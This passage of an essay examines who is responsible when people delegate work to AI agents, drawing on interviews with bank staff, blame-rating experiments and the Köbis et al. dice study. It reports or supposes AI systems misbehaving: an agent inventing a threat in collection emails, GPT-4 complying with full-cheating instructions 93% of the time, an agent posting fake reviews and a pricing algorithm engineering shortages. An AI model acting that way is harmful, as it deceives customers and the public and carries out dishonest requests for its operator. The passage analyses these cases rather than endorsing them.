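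The bank staff were in the most awkward position. One loan officer saw the system approve one customer and refuse another, though the two were friends in very similar situations. All he could tell the second was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Others thought the system had been too harsh about bankruptcies they knew were caused by medical bills or natural disasters, but they could do little to correct it. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They use the broader term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker still has to answer for a decision after the authority to make it has passed to the system.

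These workers describe answerability more than blame. They owe the customer an explanation, as the paramedic owed one to the car's owner, but the paramedic knew why she had smashed the window. A bank that makes its staff explain refusals without telling them the reasons treats both staff and customers badly. It could fix much of this by giving staff the reasons and a way to report exceptions.

The office manager has a similar problem, because she can't explain why her agent invented the threat. But she chose how much to let it do by itself, and the loan officer apparently had no such choice. If her employer had imposed the agent and forbidden her to check its emails, her situation would be much more like his. The interviews can't show how common his situation is. Each of the three arrangements also came from a single line of work, so some of the differences may have more to do with banks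 and hospitals than with AI.

### What a blame rating can settle

Experiments on blame can help an operator predict how a jury, a boss or a newspaper will treat her. They can't establish whether she deserves that treatment, because participants' blame ratings also depend on factors that should make no difference.

Carro and Lagnado gave a further group the "make money" story, but described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28. She had made exactly the same request. If ratings settled who was responsible, a company could make its customers less responsible by drawing its software as two boxes instead of one. (The two groups consisted of different people, so part of the drop may come from that.)

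The user's blame also fell when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests, even though the user had left the system unsupervised in that version too. Participants rated everyone on separate scales, so they could blame the developer without blaming the user less. They may have assumed that there was a fixed amount of blame to divide, or thought that the user could reasonably expect the developer to have tested its product.

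It is also unclear which sense of "responsible" participants have in mind, and two people who give the same number may mean different things.

Such ratings are still somewhat useful to philosophers. Köhler's comparison between a dog and a machine, for example, depends on readers agreeing with him. If a large survey found that most people disagreed, even after thinking it over, his argument would lose some of its support. But that result would only be a reason to re-examine the argument, since most people can be wrong.

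### Dice and a dial

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied the people who give the instructions, whereas the experiments described so far studied observers. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. The true total was 35 and the maximum was 60, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating.

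In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. They instructed the program in one of three ways:

- Some wrote rules, stating which number it should report for each roll.
- Some chose one of three sets of examples for it to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- Some set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

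About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated, about 75% were honest with rules, 50% with examples, and only 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were similar.

The 15% figure should be read with some care because the researchers counted every dial setting short of "maximize accuracy" as cheating. Someone who moved the dial by one notch counts as partly dishonest. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the cheaters in the dial condition cheated as much as they could.

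Köbis and colleagues think that the examples and the dial let people cheat without saying so, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. That is plausible, but they didn't confirm it directly. They asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Some people may also have taken the dial as permission, since a researcher who offers a setting labelled "maximize profit" seems to be inviting them to use it.

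People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language. In a later study, 390 participants did this, and about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant, though participants in a similar study about taxes asked for slightly more from the machine. So the large effect comes from particular ways of giving instructions, and there is little evidence that people are generally more willing to delegate dishonest tasks to a machine than to a person.

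Human and AI assistants differed much more than the people instructing them. When the instructions called for full cheating on the dice, human assistants complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93%. For the taxes, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human assistants often refused even though it lost them money. The models in these studies were old by late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an employer who makes a shady request of a clerk can half expect the clerk to object, and may come to rely on that without noticing. She has less excuse for relying on an AI agent to object unless she has some evidence that it will.

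### The sense of having acted

People normally have a sense of agency, the feeling that they control their own actions. If automation weakens that feeling, operators might take less care. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* says there is growing evidence that AI diminishes users' sense of responsibility, and describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The more drivers trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Drivers generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

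The drivers in this study still said they were responsible, so it doesn't quite show that automation weakens people's sense of responsibility. It suggests that people can sincerely accept responsibility and still not be ready to act on it, which may be more worrying. Nyilasy's participants even took more responsibility when they worked with a machine, but they were imagining a mistake, and moving a slider had no consequences for them. We would learn more from people who had actually caused harm through an AI agent and had to decide whether to apologise or pay.

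People's sense of control can also differ from the control they actually have. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) account for this by measuring "subjective control" separately from normative and moral control in an experiment where people and an AI system sort patients during a pandemic. An airline pilot may feel like a passenger after six hours on autopilot but is still the pilot. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness tends to fall as automation increases, and that their skills fade.

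The office manager may similarly have felt that she was no longer responsible for the collections, and after two weeks without reading an email, she might honestly say that the agent was running them. That feeling doesn't excuse her, because the agent was still using the permissions she had given it. But it might explain why she never thought to check, and an employer who knows that people come to feel this way shouldn't rely on her to remember to do so.

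### Not wanting to know

In the dice experiment, the only way to raise the profit was to report false numbers. Anyone who turned the dial towards profit knew this or could quickly have worked it out. Participants who used the dial did not have to write down a lie themselves, but they have no better excuse than those who told the program to report a six every time.

"Be firm" is a more innocent kind of vague instruction. There are many honest ways to be firm with a customer who hasn't paid, and managers often give instructions like this because they can't spell out everything. If the office manager didn't suspect that the agent might lie, she wasn't using vague words to avoid the truth. Whether she was careless depends on what she should have checked.

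The hard cases are those in which someone suspects what the agent may do and prefers not to find out. Suppose a hotel owner tells an agent to raise the hotel's average review to 4.5 stars by the end of the month. She realizes the agent might post fake reviews, but instead of forbidding this or checking what it posts, she switches off the daily report. The agent posts two hundred fake reviews, and she can truthfully say that she neither ordered them nor knew about them.

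The owner's ignorance is no excuse, because she arranged it herself. She is more to blame than an owner who never thought of fake reviews, since she foresaw the wrong and chose to profit from it. It is less clear whether she is as much to blame as an owner who orders them. She may have hoped that the agent would find an honest way, which counts slightly in her favour, but she also prepared an excuse in advance, which counts against her.

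One way to tell whether a goal was innocently or conveniently vague is to ask whether the person would have given the same instruction if she had known she would have to read everything the agent produced. The hotel owner would probably have added "no fake reviews", but the office manager might well have written "be firm" anyway.

A vague goal can also become harder to excuse over time. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development mentions a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and push up fares. Probably nobody had told the algorithm to cheat. But once a company has learned that its algorithm does this, it can't keep the same goal without adding limits and still claim that it only asked for profit.

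Observers may be too lenient towards people who give an AI vague instructions on purpose. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the user 37 points less when she didn't specify how to reach her goal, but in their story she had asked for something innocent and nothing suggested that she expected a crime. We therefore can't tell from their figures how people would judge someone who was deliberately vague. A better test would use a story in which the user types "make money, but don't break the law" and then, after thinking about it, deletes the second half.
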